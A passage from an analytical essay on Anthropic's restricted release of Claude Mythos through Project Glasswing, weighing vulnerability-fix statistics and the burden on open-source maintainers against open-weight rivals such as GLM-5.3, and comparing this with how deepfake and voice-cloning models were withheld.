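By May 22 the partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that large organisations also disclosed about 1,300 serious flaws in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Nobody has published how many of the flaws the partners found remain unfixed.

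Outsiders can follow the repairs only for open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Anthropic scanned this software separately and keeps a public record of the results.

| Date and measure | Flaws reported to projects | Flaws fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22, serious flaws only | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| November 2, marked as fixed in the ledger | 5,087 | 217 | 4% |
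| November 2, any patch a project has published | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The figure of 217 comes from a critical review by the security company VulnCheck. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) compares it with another 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported to projects but that had no recorded fix. *Glasswing* (KIberblick, 2026) points out that Anthropic's dashboard gives 629, because it counts patches even when the volunteers never answered the report. The higher number is the better measure of safety, since a patch protects users whether or not the volunteers responded.

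Even so, 12% is low, partly because many reports were recent. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that the ledger grew by 4,613 entries in the eight weeks before November 2, though more than a third were duplicates. It shows only 15 more fixes in that time. A fairer measure would be the share of flaws that projects fix within 90 days of a report.

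The main difficulty was human labour. In October Anthropic had identified more than 29,000 possible flaws but had checked only about 6,000 by hand, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Some volunteers had already asked the company to slow down. Poireault reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and spent time on 19 that turned out not to describe security flaws.

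Software flaws should be easier to handle than cloned voices because, in Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, a good defence exists and spreads easily, which isn't true of cloned voices. Even so, nine weeks was far too short for the open-source projects, and the time available is shrinking. According to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), other people increasingly find the same flaws it does, so from January 2027 the company will generally give software makers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before making it public.

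No one knows whether the restriction prevented attacks. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. These figures are weak evidence of the restriction's effect without an estimate of how many attacks would have followed a general release in April.

### Openness or restriction?

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepted Anthropic's case that the software industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic's researchers later argued that the time had been worthwhile. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe Glasswing as a head start that has ended, and consider GLM-5.3's safeguards too weak to prevent misuse.

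A commentary in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". It argues that governments should assume everyone will soon have such a model on their desk, and should focus on securing computers. According to Blanco's summary, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks the case for banning open models is weaker because nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after Z.ai released its weights.

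A quiet month is weak evidence, however. If GLM-5.3 caused one serious attack a year on average, there would be a 92% chance of none in any one month. Attackers also rarely announce which model they used. Lambert's observation counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but hardly against a warning about the next few years.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) objects that Anthropic asked for trust while withholding the details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's results don't rule this out, but they contradict the view that the model's skill at writing exploits was ordinary. Schneier's complaint about trust applies to any restricted release, because the people who could check the lab's claims don't have access.

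### Where the comparison with deepfakes breaks down

Frontier models cost far more to train than voice models like VoiceCraft, which a university group could afford. Few organisations could train a rival to Mythos, even from a full description. This favours restricting access to frontier weights, because keeping them private should exclude more people, and releasing them would give more help to anyone who can't pay for the training.

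Well-funded rivals reduce that advantage. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from US government testers at CAISI, found a similar gap, with an open model from June 2026 matching a Claude model from February. Restricting a frontier model may therefore gain a lab less time than Microsoft gained with VALL-E, even though frontier models cost more to train. This weakens the case for relying on restriction alone.

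Labs can also sell access to a model while keeping it on their own servers, as the voice-cloning companies do, whereas most of the withheld voice models were unavailable. This favours supervised release over secrecy or open weights, provided the lab actually watches for misuse. Grok ran on its owner's servers and still produced sexualised images on an enormous scale. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, worries more about open models because criminals can run them without any company watching.

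Much of the labs' work never goes through peer review, so a conference rule modelled on Hecht and colleagues' proposal would not cover it. That is one reason not to copy the graphics and speech communities' ethics procedures. But keeping methods secret, as OpenAI did with Voice Engine, also makes withholding a model more effective.

Finally, the worst harms from frontier models would probably be rarer than deepfake abuse but much larger. Shevlane and Dafoe note that higher stakes magnify both the good and bad consequences of a publication decision. A lab that can't tell whether publishing would do more good than harm has more reason to wait when a mistake could disable a hospital network than when it could produce one more fake advertisement. But it is also harder to learn from experience when harms are rare. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro could compare thousands of forum posts from before and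 after a website closed. A lab might see no catastrophic attack for years whether it published or waited, and could then credit its caution with preventing an attack that would not have happened anyway.

### Lessons that hold under certain conditions

Withholding a model brings a lasting benefit only if defenders use the delay. Detector developers made little progress in the time they gained when Microsoft withheld VALL-E. Glasswing's partners used their time much better, but the volunteers could not keep up with repairs. A lab that restricts a model should therefore pay for repairs as well as searches. Even if defenders do nothing, a delay prevents harm such as fraud while it lasts. That is a good reason to withhold a dangerous model briefly, but the protection ends once an equivalent model arrives.

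If defenders can work from a model's output, a lab should share the output without releasing the model, as NVIDIA did by giving detection researchers early images from StyleGAN3. If they have to run the model on their own confidential code, as Glasswing's partners did, they need supervised access to it. Either way the lab decides who counts as a defender, which is the concentration of power Ovadya and Whittlestone warned about. Fifty organisations had access to Mythos in April, while their smaller competitors had to wait. An independent body could choose the recipients, but it would need the lab's cooperation and would probably take longer.

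If a lab can't predict how people will misuse a model, it should first release it in a form it can withdraw. Microsoft could not recall VibeVoice after publishing its weights, whereas a company can switch off a hosted model in minutes. Withdrawing a model is much less useful once a rival publishes comparable weights, because determined attackers can use those instead and the lab mostly cuts off honest customers. Hosting also excludes some defenders, such as a hospital that is not allowed to send its data to an outside company.

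Outside review can change a release only if it happens beforehand and the reviewer has the power to block it. Conference ethics committees usually act too late, while payment firms had power over Civitai. But a powerful reviewer may be as unaccountable as those firms were. A government reviewer would be more accountable but would have little power over labs abroad, so a strict American review could delay Anthropic and leave Z.ai free to release first.

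If a lab wants credit for a restriction, it has to publish figures that others can check. Anthropic's ledger is better than anything the voice-cloning companies have published, and it gave VulnCheck and KIberblick real numbers to argue about. More detail would make their dispute easier to settle, but Anthropic gives mostly totals because details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. The company could show the full records to an auditor in confidence, though everyone else would then have to trust the auditor.
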